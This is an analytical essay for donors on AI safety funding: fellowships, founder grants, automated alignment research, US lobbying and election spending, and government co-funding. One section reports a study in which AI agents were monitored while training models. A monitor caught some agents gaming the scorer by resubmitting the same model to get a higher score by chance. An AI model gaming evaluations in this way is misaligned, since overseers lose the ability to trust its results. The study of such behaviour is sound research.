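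The data on where alumni work are too poor to show how large the subsidy is. MATS surveyed alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and published results by cohort for 106 of them. Averaged across the cohorts, about 95% were at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a frontier lab. These categories must overlap, since the shares add up to more than 100%, but the page doesn't define either one. Its summary also gives a lower range for safety organisations, 50–80% or more. Some fellows may have counted a lab because their mentor worked there.

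Evidence from an earlier and much smaller group suggests the opposite. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* looked at fellows who had stayed on for extra months of research. By December 2024, 61% worked full-time on AI safety, a third were independent researchers, 22% were doing doctorates and 17% had no job. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of any of them succeeding. The labs have grown a lot since then. MATS could settle this by publishing the current main employer of every graduate, with the labs listed separately.

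Defenders of the programmes argue, among other things, that safety staff can influence a lab from inside. Astral Codex Ten describes one attempt, a new Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to unite employees of several companies and hold their chief executives to promises to slow down. It's unclear whether any of its members came through donor-funded training.

Lab staff also sometimes leave for nonprofits. Miles Brundage went from OpenAI to AVERI, but he didn't enter the field through a programme like MATS, so his move is weak evidence of what MATS graduates will do. More lab staff may be able to afford such a move in 2027, when Anthropic's employees can sell more of their shares.

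A third reply is that labs and nonprofits hire from the same pool. I find it more convincing because it doesn't depend on anyone's later choices.

If a new graduate takes a job at a lab, the lab has less reason to hire somebody away from METR, but only if there are fewer good candidates than jobs.

Donors could also ask labs to refund the cost of training any fellow they hire within two years. The refunds should go into a common fund, because a programme that earned money from each lab hire would have a reason to steer its fellows towards labs. Until labs agree to something like this, donors get more for their money from training in policy, theory and running organisations, because those graduates are less likely to join a lab.

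### Whether junior researchers are still scarce

Weronika Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, according to Thomas-Walters. Żurek thinks the field is shorter of senior mentors, managers, grantmakers and people who can build programmes than it is of fellows. At MATS, though, the number of mentors rose by 75% in a year while the number of fellows rose by 22%. The field doesn't seem to be running out of mentors in general, though it may be running out of the best ones.

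Experienced people are applying too. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders and recruiters already in it. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Another hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance. Yet interviewees said some jobs stayed empty for months, and one candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a role managing a small team.

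Many of the interviewees came forward after reading an earlier article on the problem, so frustrated applicants are probably over-represented. Employers had complaints too, and one found that people with impressive operations records did surprisingly badly in work trials. If employers can't tell which of 670 applicants are good, another training programme will mostly give them more applications to read. A donor could do more by funding experienced recruiters whom several small nonprofits share, or paid trials that let an employer take a chance on an outsider.

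There are few programmes for people in mid-career. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* identifies only one workshop designed for them, and it may never run again. The paper suggests approaching promising people directly instead of waiting for applications.

### Project Tailwind

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of grant:

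- $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea and build a team over 9 to 18 months
- $2 million to $20 million to launch and grow an organisation over 18 to 36 months
- $20 million to more than $200 million for exceptional founders or organisations with a strong record

Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* calls talent the bottleneck and compares AI with aviation, which has accident investigators and certification bodies. Coefficient Giving thinks many people now at frontier labs could do more by starting their own projects. It is paying for scouts, offering a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder, and encouraging founders to pay themselves and their staff competitive salaries.

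Coefficient is clearly not short of money, since it offers a reward for finding people to take it. But Tailwind may also reflect a shortage of staff time, which Coefficient says is the main limit on its impact. One grant of $20 million takes far fewer decisions than forty of $500,000, so a funder with too few grantmakers has a reason to prefer large new organisations even if small ones would do as much good. Most of Coefficient's grants of over $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

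People in the field disagree about how much to value founders. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argues that the field gives researchers and writers too much status compared with people who build organisations, though he acknowledges that he has an interest as a founder himself. MATS has since opened a track for founders (*MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*). One reply to Kidd's post pointed out that the most obvious founders to come out of AI safety started Anthropic and OpenAI. A donor who thinks those companies made the danger worse should want to know what a new founder plans to build before counting them as a gain for the field.

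New organisations also need staff, and they often hire them from existing ones. Tailwind itself advises some people to join or start a team at an existing organisation instead. There is little evidence about how well earlier attempts worked. Catalyze Impact ran a London programme for eleven young organisations in the winter of 2024/25, and several received initial funding, but that doesn't show whether they did useful work.

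Tailwind makes general start-up funding for AI safety a poor choice for other donors. They could instead make grants smaller than Tailwind's minimum, such as $50,000 for someone to spend three months finding out whether an idea is any good. They could also back founders who can't accept Coefficient's money, or pay an experienced manager to help a new organisation through its first year.

### Training people while research becomes automated

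Much of the training for new safety researchers will come too late if AI systems can do most safety research by the time the trainees finish. Somebody who joins MATS in June 2027 and stays for a 12-month extension will finish around September 2028, and a five-year doctorate that starts in 2027 will end in 2032.

In an August 2026 experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behaviour out of a model (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). Kirchner works at Anthropic, and Chen was in its fellowship programme.

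The study covered ten failures that public tests can measure: agreeing with a user's false belief, complying with disguised harmful requests, obeying instructions hidden in data, seeking power, lying under pressure, making unsupported claims, social bias, leaking personal information, exploiting loopholes in a task, and hiding uncertainty. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, and used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests, and the agents could see each other's scores and code.

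Chen and colleagues took several precautions against false success. A method scored zero unless it improved the model on every test, and they rejected methods that clearly damaged its mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know there was a further, hidden test. On that test, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The improvements also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. A monitor detected cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

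For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long would cost around $130, at about $4 an hour each, not counting GPUs or the initial literature survey. The researchers earned $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 per idea.

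This comparison favours the agents. They could test an idea, see the score and try again, while each human idea got a single try. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck helped. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems, say the comparison isn't direct, and note that researchers at frontier labs might have done better. A fairer test would let the humans revise their ideas as often as the agents did.

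Another result is more worrying for training programmes. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that a junior researcher's suggestion for fixing a well-measured fault may soon be worth very little. It doesn't mean that human work was useless, because both sets of agents had read the same research by humans.

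Much safety research has no test that gives a reliable score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research could contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone confident in a model that isn't safe. Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, is one of the paper's four authors. Someone has to decide what to measure and recognise when a good score is misleading. Chen and colleagues expect humans to keep choosing or building the tests.

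Donors should pay for fewer fellowships in which people try standard fixes on standard tests, and more in which they design tests, look for errors in automated research or supervise AI agents. But people usually learn to judge research by doing simpler research first. A programme could instead have fellows check the agents' work from the first week, and mentors could plant some errors in it to see which ones the fellows miss. If automation arrives soon, short programmes and mid-career hires also look better than doctorates, since an experienced security engineer or auditor can be useful within months.

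## Policy research, lobbying and election spending

Donors can train auditors and pay for standards, but only a law can make an unwilling lab submit to an audit. People call most of the work behind such laws "policy", a term that covers research, lobbying and election spending. A think tank that works out what an auditor of a frontier lab should examine is doing research, and so is an academic who explains it to a committee. Asking a senator to vote for an audit bill is lobbying, and buying advertisements to help her keep her seat is election spending. American law treats these activities so differently that research is the only one many large donors can easily fund.

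### What US law allows

| Body | Lobbying on bills | Elections | Gifts deductible? | Donors public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Almost none | None | Yes | Yes |
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Within limits | None | Yes | Usually not |
| 501(c)(4) group | Unlimited | Some, but not as its main activity | No | Usually not |
| Traditional political action committee (PAC) | Rarely does any | Gives limited sums to candidates | No | Yes |
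| Super PAC | Rarely does any | Unlimited advertising, but no gifts to candidates | No | Yes, though the donor may be a 501(c)(4) |

In the 2026 elections, one person could give a candidate for Congress up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. A person could give a traditional PAC up to $5,000 a year. Contributions to super PACs have no limit, which is why the large sums go there.

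Public charities have more freedom to influence policy than many donors assume. A charity that opts into the standard spending test can spend 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget on lobbying and a falling share of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. A charity with a $2 million budget could therefore spend $250,000. By comparison, the Center for AI Safety's 501(c)(4) arm, one of the better-known lobbying groups on the safety side, spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. The tax rules also count only attempts to influence legislation as lobbying, so a charity can press a government agency to change a regulation without using any of its allowance.

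Private foundations face tighter rules and pay a penalty tax if they spend money on lobbying or earmark a grant for it. They may give general support to a charity that does some lobbying, and they may fund a 501(c)(4)'s charitable projects if they monitor the spending, but many prefer to avoid the trouble. Most donor-advised funds and company matching schemes also exclude 501(c)(4) groups. Coefficient Giving can fund them but has done so sparingly. It gave $3 million to one, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), in 2024, while its grants to research and training groups have run to tens of millions. Much of this work therefore depends on individuals giving their own money.

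A gift to a 501(c)(4) costs an individual more than an equal gift to a charity, because it isn't tax-deductible. A donor who earns $5 million a year and gives $1 million to a charity can deduct $975,000, because since 2026 the federal deduction has excluded gifts up to 0.5% of income. At the top rate of 35% for deductions, that saves her $341,250, so the gift costs her $658,750. Ignoring state taxes, a 501(c)(4) gift of $658,750 would cost her the same.

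For many Anthropic employees the difference is far larger. If the company's three-to-one match covers only 501(c)(3) charities, as seems likely, the charity would end up with $4 million. A dollar given to the lobbying group would have to do about six times as much good as a dollar given to the charity. Employees with this match should usually give the matched money to charities and leave lobbying to donors without a match.

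### Should donors move money from research to lobbying?

Some people who advise donors think that lobbying now deserves much of the money going to safety research. Their argument has four premises:

1. Safety research prevents harm only if labs use it.
2. Labs are competing, so they won't all adopt methods that slow them down unless a law makes them.
3. The industry spends far more on lobbying than safety groups do, and so tends to get its way.
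4. Research groups have plenty of money and lobbying groups have very little.

Labs adopt some research without a law requiring it. By 2026, Anthropic was monitoring its own agents, a kind of safeguard that Redwood Research had developed with donors' money. Premise 2 is more convincing for methods that slow a lab down or reduce its sales, but laws passed so far don't require particular methods. Under California's SB 53, the developer decides what goes into its safety framework, so a lab could obey the law while ignoring a better technique. Legislators also can't require a reliable test for deception until somebody invents one, so cutting research to pay for lobbying would eventually leave lobbyists with less to ask for.

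The usual evidence for premise 3 is that eight large technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025. The figure comes from Minkin, who added up their filings for Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. For the whole year, Issue One counted $71 million from eight companies. Its latest figure, $41.8 million for January to June 2026, isn't comparable with the $36 million because it covers eleven companies and their trade associations. Those organisations spent $38 million in the first half of 2025, so their spending rose by about 10%.

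These totals include everything the companies lobby about, and nobody outside the companies knows how much went on opposing safety rules. ByteDance is among the eight, and its main problem in Washington in 2025 was a law requiring it to sell TikTok. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). It has to worry about children's safety and competition law as well as AI.

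The AI companies also disagree with each other, and some favour more oversight, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. (The three filings listed in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) add up to $5.79 million, and the article attributes the gap to accounting methods.) Those filings and the half-year figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) put spending in the first nine months of the year at about $5.6 million for Anthropic and $3.8 million for OpenAI. Anthropic's lobbying covered safety standards, among other subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic has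 its own interests, so donors shouldn't count its lobbying as theirs, but they shouldn't count all of it as opposition either.

The industry outspent everyone else in 2025 but didn't get what it most wanted, a ten-year ban on state AI laws that large technology companies strongly backed. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July, just after the six months in which the eight companies spent their $36 million.

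Lobbying may work better on subjects that few voters follow. Nvidia raised its lobbying spending from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025. That year, the Trump administration loosened limits on selling its chips to China, and congressional negotiators dropped a measure that would have made chipmakers serve American buyers first. Nvidia's chief executive also had direct access to the president, so the spending may not explain these outcomes. But if lobbying does work better on such subjects, a safety group should have its lobbyists work on details such as which records an auditor may see, where a few well-informed people can change a clause and nobody is running advertisements.

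Premise 4 is weaker than it was. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports stricter AI rules, and another $20 million in July. Still, most of the new money has gone to one network, and a small lobbying group outside it could do a lot with a modest gift. The amount Resolution's grant provides per researcher per year would nearly triple the 2025 spending of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. It is unclear whether that would change a law, but moving a few per cent of a research budget to such a group would barely affect the research.

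### What election money achieved in 2026

Two networks funded by people in the AI industry opposed each other in the midterm elections. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First started a few months later to counter it. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First's total is self-reported.

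| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | Over $63M | At least $54M |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $15M for him | $8M against him |

The safety side outspent its main opponent, which hardly anyone expected in the spring. Both spent far less than Elon Musk, who put more than $445 million into the elections.

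Bores wrote New York's AI safety law and then ran for Congress in Manhattan. Public First spent nearly a quarter of its money supporting him, almost twice what Leading the Future spent against him, but he lost the June primary. Leading the Future also gained little from his defeat. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned gift of $25 million, and the super PAC's only named Democratic donor later said he wouldn't give again.

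Neither network's win record shows much about the effect of its spending. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted nine losses in the first twelve competitive races called, but that count includes the cryptocurrency industry, whose largest super PAC alone spent $166 million. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits voters' anger about data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress. Some of Public First's candidates would have won anyway in such a year.

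Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee their support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Public First could have the same problem, and its job is harder because it needs to get bills passed, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, while its opponents only need to block them.

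The press misunderstood Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action for months. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* described it as support for a group backing candidates, and many other outlets assumed it would pay for campaign advertising. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* later reported that Anthropic had barred the group from using the money in federal elections. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports that the second gift excluded state and local races too. It also reports that Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC and that several employees together gave $2.15 million in one quarter.

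The restriction separates Anthropic's money from elections less than it seems to. A 501(c)(4) usually tries to keep election work below half of its spending. If Public First Action spent Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it could spend almost $40 million of other people's money on elections and stay under half. It could also move unrestricted gifts from education to campaigns. Transformer also pointed out that politicians and donors took the group more seriously while they thought Anthropic's money was backing its candidates.

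For a donor planning for 2028, the Bores race is a reason not to put $15 million behind one candidate. Some donor advisers think gifts to well-chosen politicians and PACs do about five times as much good as gifts to the best lobbying groups. That could be true of early gifts made directly to a campaign, since campaigns pay less than super PACs for television time. But because these gifts are limited to $3,500, a rich donor can't give much this way alone.

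### The fight over the Trahan-Obernolte bill

In *The Flood* (July 2026), the AI policy writer Leicht argued that the wealth about to reach lab employees could damage the cause they want to help. Only a few safety groups in Washington have lobbyists, super PACs and good contacts, so new donors would have to give heavily to those groups or hold off. Too much money through a few visible groups provokes opponents and ties the whole movement to the tactics those groups have already chosen.

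His main example is a draft bill that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released in June. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety plan, hire licensed auditors to check every six months that they were following it, and report serious incidents. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, states would lose the power to regulate how companies develop AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Both the audit duties and the limits on states would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

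Leicht thought the bill's safety gains were real and that it was debatable whether they justified the loss of state powers, but the leading safety groups rejected the draft outright. ARI ran advertisements against Trahan that left out the bill's safety provisions and linked the loss of state powers to murders and school shootings, and one ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

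The opponents had serious reasons. Brad Carson, president of ARI and a co-founder of Public First, said that state legislators had protected people for two decades while Congress stalled, and that restricting them would be "a generational mistake" (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). The AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, objected to any limit on what states could do to protect workers. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

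The bill would also have replaced existing laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labelling AI content, as well as the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If the Trump administration enforced the federal version weakly, those states could no longer step in. That seems to me the best reason for a safety group to reject the bill.

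Leicht attributes the rejection mainly to strategy. The groups expected public concern to keep growing and to get them a better deal later. They had also built a very broad alliance against the 2025 ban on state laws, and most of its members would never give up state powers in exchange for rules about frontier labs. He calls both choices reasonable, admits that he liked the draft, and thinks it would probably have failed anyway. In his view, the lasting harm is that the next politician who cares about safety but disagrees with the alliance on something else has now seen what happened to Trahan.

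The November elections made waiting look like a better bet. Democrats won Congress, and two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. The architects of two state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won House seats with Public First's help. But the groups still have to get a better bill past the Senate and a president who dislikes regulation, and labs will keep training models in the meantime.

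Leicht also worried that heavy spending had put candidates off talking about AI at all. That doesn't fit the autumn campaign, when dozens of Democrats ran against the technology industry and won. But they talked a lot about data centres and less about audits, so his fear that the subject would turn into crude populism remains plausible.

He wants donors to build a wider range of groups, including ones willing to bargain. If a second safety group had offered Trahan its acceptance of the limits on states in exchange for a clause letting auditors publish their findings, she would have had a reason to add one. When every safety group says no, a sponsor gains nothing by improving the safety provisions. The risk is that the industry makes a deal with whichever group asks for least and then tells Congress that "the safety community" is satisfied. A donor could reduce that risk by asking a new group,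 before funding it, which concessions it would never make.

### Why the donor's name matters

Coefficient Giving says that money is less interchangeable in policy than in areas such as delivering health services, where a clinic can use any donor's dollar in the same way. A suspicious reader of a paper urging Republicans to support AI audits, for example, will first look up who funded it. Coefficient Giving therefore wants right-of-centre groups to have right-of-centre donors and European groups to have European ones, and it usually advises other donors on their AI safety giving instead of pooling their money.

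A right-of-centre group in Washington has to persuade people who may know that Moskovitz has long given to Democrats. A group working on European policy has to answer officials who wonder why an American donor whose fortune comes partly from Anthropic shares is paying for advice on how strictly to enforce the EU's AI Act. Better research can't settle these questions, even for a thoroughly honest think tank.

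Donors tied to a lab have the same problem, but worse. Pigman (2026) reports in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" when the company made its first gift to Public First Action. Regulatory capture means bending the rules to suit a company instead of the public. The accusation gives senators who dislike a safety bill an easy reason to ignore it.

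A conservative businessman in Ohio who gives $500,000 a year to a local policy group may therefore achieve more than Coefficient could with twice as much. But he has to make his own decisions. If he only passes on Coefficient's recommendations, and a reporter finds out, the group will appear to have hidden its real backer. Donors who want to widen the range of funders should introduce him to several groups and accept his choice even if they dislike it.

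### The democratic objection

Voters didn't choose Moskovitz, Amodei or Brockman to write AI law, but a few very rich people like them can pay for the studies legislators read, the lobbyists who explain those studies and the campaigns that decide who gets elected. People who disagree with all of these donors, for instance because they care more about electricity bills than superintelligence, have no comparable way to be heard.

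In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies, through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics worried that the fellows would persuade officials to focus on distant catastrophes and to adopt licensing rules that could protect the largest labs. The defence is that Congress pays badly and has few technical staff, and that scientific societies have sent it fellows since the 1970s. Elected members supervise the fellows and can ignore their advice.

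That reply is good if the fellows' offices could have got similar help elsewhere. It is weaker if one donor pays for most of the people in Washington who understand frontier models, because members of Congress can't easily tell whether advice reflects the evidence or the donor's preferences in choosing advisers. A donor could partly address this by letting a panel that includes critics of its views select the fellows, and by publishing where each fellow works.

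Donors who favour regulation also reply that the public is on their side. In an Annenberg survey cited by Hendrix, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. This helps their case, but people who want more regulation may not want the rules a particular donor prefers. On election day, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, a policy few AI safety donors have made a priority. The advertisements against Trahan show how a group can use public fear about one issue to campaign on another.

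Another common reply is that industry would dominate the debate if safety donors stayed out. Public First has made it harder to claim that the safety side is always outspent, and part of its money comes from the industry anyway. But Brockman has already given $25 million, and a safety donor who stays out on principle leaves the spending to people with fewer scruples. The stronger objection is to secrecy. Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors, so a voter who sees one of its advertisements may have no way to find out who paid for it. A donor to a 501(c)(4) can voluntarily publish the gift and any restrictions on its use. Doing so would have saved reporters months of confusion about Anthropic's first $20 million.

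## Persuading governments to pay instead

Lobbyists can ask a legislature for money as well as for rules. A donor who spends $1 million on lobbying might bring in $100 million of taxpayers' money, which would fund far more research than the donor could have funded directly.

Much safety research is a public good. One person's use of it doesn't leave less for others, and its producers can't easily keep anyone from using it, so each possible funder has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. Taxation is the usual remedy, and governments have far more money than donors. Congress gave the National Science Foundation $8.8 billion for 2026, about five times what all donors are likely to give AI safety that year. On this argument, donors do the most good by persuading governments to fund safety research.

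Governments have a reason to wait for each other to pay, because when Britain's AISI finds a flaw in an American model, Americans benefit for free. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities in their mid-2026 models and CAISI with none. A government with a large science budget may still spend little on AI safety, as CAISI's budget shows.

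Public money makes the most sense for research that is too large for most donors. O'Brien and colleagues thought that $10 million was too little for some important areas, such as securing the supply chain behind AI models, and that these would need larger programmes lasting several years. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution shows that one donor can now pay for a programme of that size, but few others could.

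### How much the lobbying has to achieve

Suppose a donor spends $1 million lobbying a legislature to appropriate $100 million for AI safety. Suppose also that each public dollar does 30% as much good as a dollar the donor spends directly, because officials would also fund work the donor wouldn't choose. The appropriation would then be worth $30 million of the donor's own grants, so the lobbying breaks even if it raises the chance of success by 1/30, or about 3.3 percentage points. These figures are illustrative.

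The answer changes if the government takes the money from other safety work.

| Source of the $100M | Net gain, in the donor's dollars | Rise in the chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets unrelated to safety | $30M | 3.3 points |
| Half from equally good public safety work | $15M | 6.7 points |
| Nine-tenths from equally good public safety work | $3M | 33 points |
| Half from public safety work that does twice as much good | None | No rise is enough |

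Before paying for a campaign, a donor should therefore ask which budget would shrink. One example is the White House's 2027 request for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency. It would add $17 million for AI, nearly all of it for CAISI, and cut quantum science by $28 million and biotechnology by $19 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Those cuts would hardly matter to a donor who worries only about AI, but one who also worries about engineered pathogens should check what the biotechnology money was for.

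Public budgets also tend to continue from year to year, which makes lobbying look better. An extra $10 million a year for six years comes to $60 million, so a $1 million campaign would need to raise the chance of securing that money by about 5.6 percentage points. But the donor may have to pay for lobbying every year to keep the funding.

The weakest input to the estimate is the effect of the lobbying. Nobody can observe whether a campaign raised the chance of success by 3 percentage points or not at all, and every group that signed a letter can claim credit for the result.

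### The campaign for CAISI's budget

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer reports that a $10 million government loan, spread over two years, brings CAISI's 2026 funding to about $15 million.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which Coefficient Giving has funded, joined 25 other organisations in April to ask House appropriators for more money for NIST and CAISI. The signatories included Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm.

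The group had led a similar letter in 2025, but CAISI's appropriation stayed the same. The spending agreement gave it "up to $10,000,000", in the wording reproduced in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*, which sets a maximum and no minimum. MacKenzie wrote in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, on the group's website, that NIST's overall budget would rise from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion. But according to the House Science Committee's figures, $663 million of the new budget was for one-off projects chosen by members of Congress, almost as much as the $690 million increase.

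In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously backed a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would only permit this spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. Transformer's sources pointed to a procedural rule that stops a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by appropriators, currently $20 million. The committee did add to CAISI's work by approving an amendment that tells it to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research, according to the committee's record of the session.

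CAISI would probably get some extra money without donors' help. The committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat both want to give it more, and the White House has asked for $27 million, so lobbyists can't raise the chance of an increase much. They could do more on details that have fewer supporters, such as the $20 million ceiling or CAISI's freedom to publish. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. A clause restoring that freedom might be worth more than another $10 million.

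Lobbying for money can also conflict with a group's other aims. The draft bill from Trahan and Obernolte would have authorised $100 million for CAISI, but Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigned against it because it would also have limited state laws. The group may have been right, but a donor who had funded it mainly to get CAISI a bigger budget would have seen it help defeat the largest increase on offer.

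CAISI's budget for 2027 is still unsettled. Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October (The Vanguard USA, *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*, 2026). Neenan's *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027* (2026) reported that government funding runs out on 11 December and that Congress may pass another stopgap instead of a full budget.

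### Sharing the cost of a public programme

A donor can also offer to pay part of the cost of a government agency's new programme. This appeals to private foundations because they can do it without lobbying a legislature.

Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a research programme on making machine-learning systems safe. The call for proposals offered $20 million in total and took a year to negotiate, according to *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*. NSF then announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. Judging by its summaries, only two were mainly about generative AI, and several of the others concerned robots, self-driving cars or power grids. Some of that research may also apply to chatbots, which can face situations unlike anything in their training, but a donor worried about advanced AI would probably have chosen different projects.

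Suppose the whole $5 million went into those 11 projects, and NSF would otherwise have spent its own $5.9 million on research that did nothing for safety. The partnership then did more good than $5 million of direct grants only if the average project did at least 46% as much good per dollar as one Open Philanthropy would have picked. If the $5 million helped bring about the full $20 million, the threshold falls to 25%. The projects may have met either threshold. But NSF now lists the programme as archived on its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page, so the gift doesn't seem to have created a lasting public budget for safety research.

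Britain's Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is closer to what a safety donor would choose. It started in July 2025 with £15 million and had £27 million by the first awards in February 2026. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists partners including government bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF. OpenAI's £5.6 million was nearly half of the money added after the launch. AISI did not break down the rest, so it's hard to tell whether donors drew in public money or the government's programme drew in the donors.

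Other donors could also use the project's reviews of the proposals it didn't fund. AISI received more than 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60 projects. Funding the other 41 at the average award of £450,000 would cost about £18 million. Some presumably deserved rejection, but expert reviewers have already assessed them all. With the applicants' consent, a donor could read those assessments and fund the best proposals within weeks.

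Those applicants may have to wait a while for another chance. The UK government promised a second round in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said it would open in the summer of 2026. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme is now unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

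A donor who joins such a programme should ask for two conditions in writing. The agency should add money it wasn't already planning to spend on safety, since otherwise the donation may only replace the agency's own spending. The donor should also have a say in the call for proposals, though not in who wins, or it may end up paying for work outside its aims, such as making delivery robots safer.

### Pilots that governments take over

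Donors can also fund small projects in the hope that governments will adopt them. According to Coefficient Giving, national institutes have adopted Cybench and LAB-Bench, and AISI now does the kind of control research that Redwood pioneered.

In these cases governments adopted the method but did not necessarily take on the cost. An institute can run a public test without paying for it, and somebody still has to write harder questions once models can answer the old ones. A donor who wants to stop paying needs the institute to agree to maintain the test as well as run it.

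A pilot is safer than lobbying because the donor still has the product if the government isn't interested. For example, suppose a $2 million pilot would do as much good as $1.5 million of ordinary grants even without government adoption. If a government adopted it and spent $5 million a year on it for four years, that $20 million would be worth another $6 million of ordinary grants at the same 0.3 rate. The pilot would need only an 8% chance of adoption to break even, while a $2 million lobbying campaign would have to raise the chance of the same government spending by 33 percentage points.

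But donors may pay for a pilot that a government would have funded itself. AISI builds its own tests and has a large budget, so it might have produced something like Cybench anyway. CAISI is less likely to have done so, but it also has fewer staff to run and maintain what donors give it. Before paying for a pilot, a donor should find an official who wants it and ask what would stop the institute from adopting it. The obstacle may be administrative, such as a security rule about where the software can run.

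### Whether governments can be trusted with the work

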